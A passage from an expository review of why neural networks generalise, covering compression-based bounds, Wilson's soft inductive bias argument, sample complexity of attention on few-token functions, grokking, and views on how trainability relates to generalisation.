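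This bound still grows with width, so it shows that extra size does little harm but not that it helps. It also weakens quickly if some labels are wrong, because a share $\epsilon$ of wrong labels makes the bound on the error proportional to $W\epsilon$. With a width of 1,000 and 1 per cent of labels wrong, $W\epsilon$ is 10, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Wilson's case that nothing here is special to deep learning

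Wilson argues that researchers never needed a new theory of generalisation to explain double descent or why networks can fit random labels. A model that can represent almost anything can still generalise, provided that it leans towards simple solutions when several fit the data. He calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent.

His example is a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ on its coefficients, where $\gamma$ is greater than 1. If $\gamma$ is 2, the penalty on the coefficient of $x^{20}$ is about a million times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. Given points on a straight line, the model fits a straight line. Given pure noise, it uses the high-order terms and fits the noise perfectly. It can therefore both generalise and memorise, like the networks of Zhang and colleagues.

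The formal version is an old bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function $h$ in a countable set satisfies

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the error rate on new data, $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on $n$ training examples, and $P(h)$ is a weight given to $h$ before seeing the data. If a trained network can be stored in $C$ bits, $\ln(1/P)$ is roughly $C \ln 2$.

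The bound can be informative for a network trained on true labels, but not for one that fits random labels. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, if a network compresses to 8,000 bits, its error on new data is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. But 50,000 random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and no network that reproduces them can be stored in much less. The bound then exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Wilson cites an actual bound of 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

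This explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why gradient descent produces one. Wilson says larger trained networks are often more compressible and calls the reason an open question. He mainly suggests that flat solutions occupy more volume. He cites guess-and-check as support, but the later experiments with better starting weights weaken that support. He also accepts that some features of deep learning are distinctive, including how networks learn their own representations.

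### Attention and functions of a few tokens

For attention, a function is simple in the relevant sense if it depends on few tokens. Suppose the answer is a yes-or-no function of three binary tokens among 1,000. There are about 166 million ways to choose the three tokens and 256 functions of three bits, so specifying one function takes about 35 bits. With a million tokens, it takes about 65 bits. If a model is biased towards such functions, the number of examples it needs should therefore grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

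Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved in 2022 that a single attention head with moderate weights can represent a function of a few tokens. They also proved that, for transformers with weights of limited size, the number of examples needed to generalise grows only logarithmically with sequence length. The theorem applies if training finds such weights, but it doesn't show that it will.

In 2024 Zixuan Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to take a sequence of vectors and a short list of positions, and output the average of the vectors at those positions. The trained model also works on sequences longer than those it trained on. A fully connected network cannot approximate the answer unless its width grows with the total size of the input. Its first layer applies the same weights whatever the list contains, so it must pass on every vector, whereas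 attention can use the list to choose which vectors to pass on. However, the relevant positions are part of the input in this task, and a model processing ordinary text has to work them out.

A task can need few examples and still be hard to train. In the simple model of Zucchet and colleagues, the training time attention takes to find the relevant token is roughly proportional to sequence length, not to its logarithm. In parity, a more extreme case, a few dozen examples are enough to identify which 3 of 1,000 bits determine the answer, but gradient descent struggles to find them.

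### Generalising long after fitting

A network can also start to generalise long after its training loss has fallen. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within about 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half of the table stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

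In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a similar network trained on addition. They found that it first memorised the examples, then built a general method based on waves of different frequencies, and finally lost the memorised answers. Weight decay drove this in their experiments, because the general method needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Test accuracy jumped only at the end, although the method had been forming for a long time. Attention can likewise improve while the loss is on a plateau.

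### Three views of the connection

Evidence that the solutions easiest to train also generalise is mixed. Volume estimates support the idea, as does the finding by Devansh Arpit and colleagues in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. But networks also fit random labels easily and learn nothing useful from them. In tests by Peleg and Hein, gradient descent found much better solutions than the typical random one, so good solutions were not simply the most common ones. The evidence better supports a claim about order, that training reaches simple solutions before complicated ones when both fit the data. Grokking is an exception even to this, since the network memorises the answers first.

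Another view is that training and generalisation share a cause, the structure of the data. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a growing share of labels, training slowed and the error on new images rose steadily. Attention gets its first useful training signal from word statistics, which also hold in new text. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that part of this structure lies in the inputs alone. Even when the labels are random, a network's weights line up with the directions in which the images vary most, and this can help when the network later trains on new images. But networks also fit pure noise quickly, so structure is not necessary for easy training, at least when the network has enough weights and can train on the data many times.

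The last view is that successful training and generalisation are independent. The clearest evidence is the random-label experiment, followed closely by the fully connected and convolutional networks that both fitted the true labels but scored 52 and 86 per cent respectively on new images. These results prove only that neither property guarantees the other, which is a weaker claim than independence. If the two were independent, there would be no reason for corrupted labels to harm both.

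The shared-cause view fits this evidence best, though most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that saw their training data many times. In language-model pretraining, a falling loss already reflects performance on similar new text, so the open question is how well the model does on unfamiliar kinds of text or on new tasks. Neither random-label experiments nor flatness measurements have settled that question. In the vision transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared, flatness predicted performance on unfamiliar images no better than on familiar ones.
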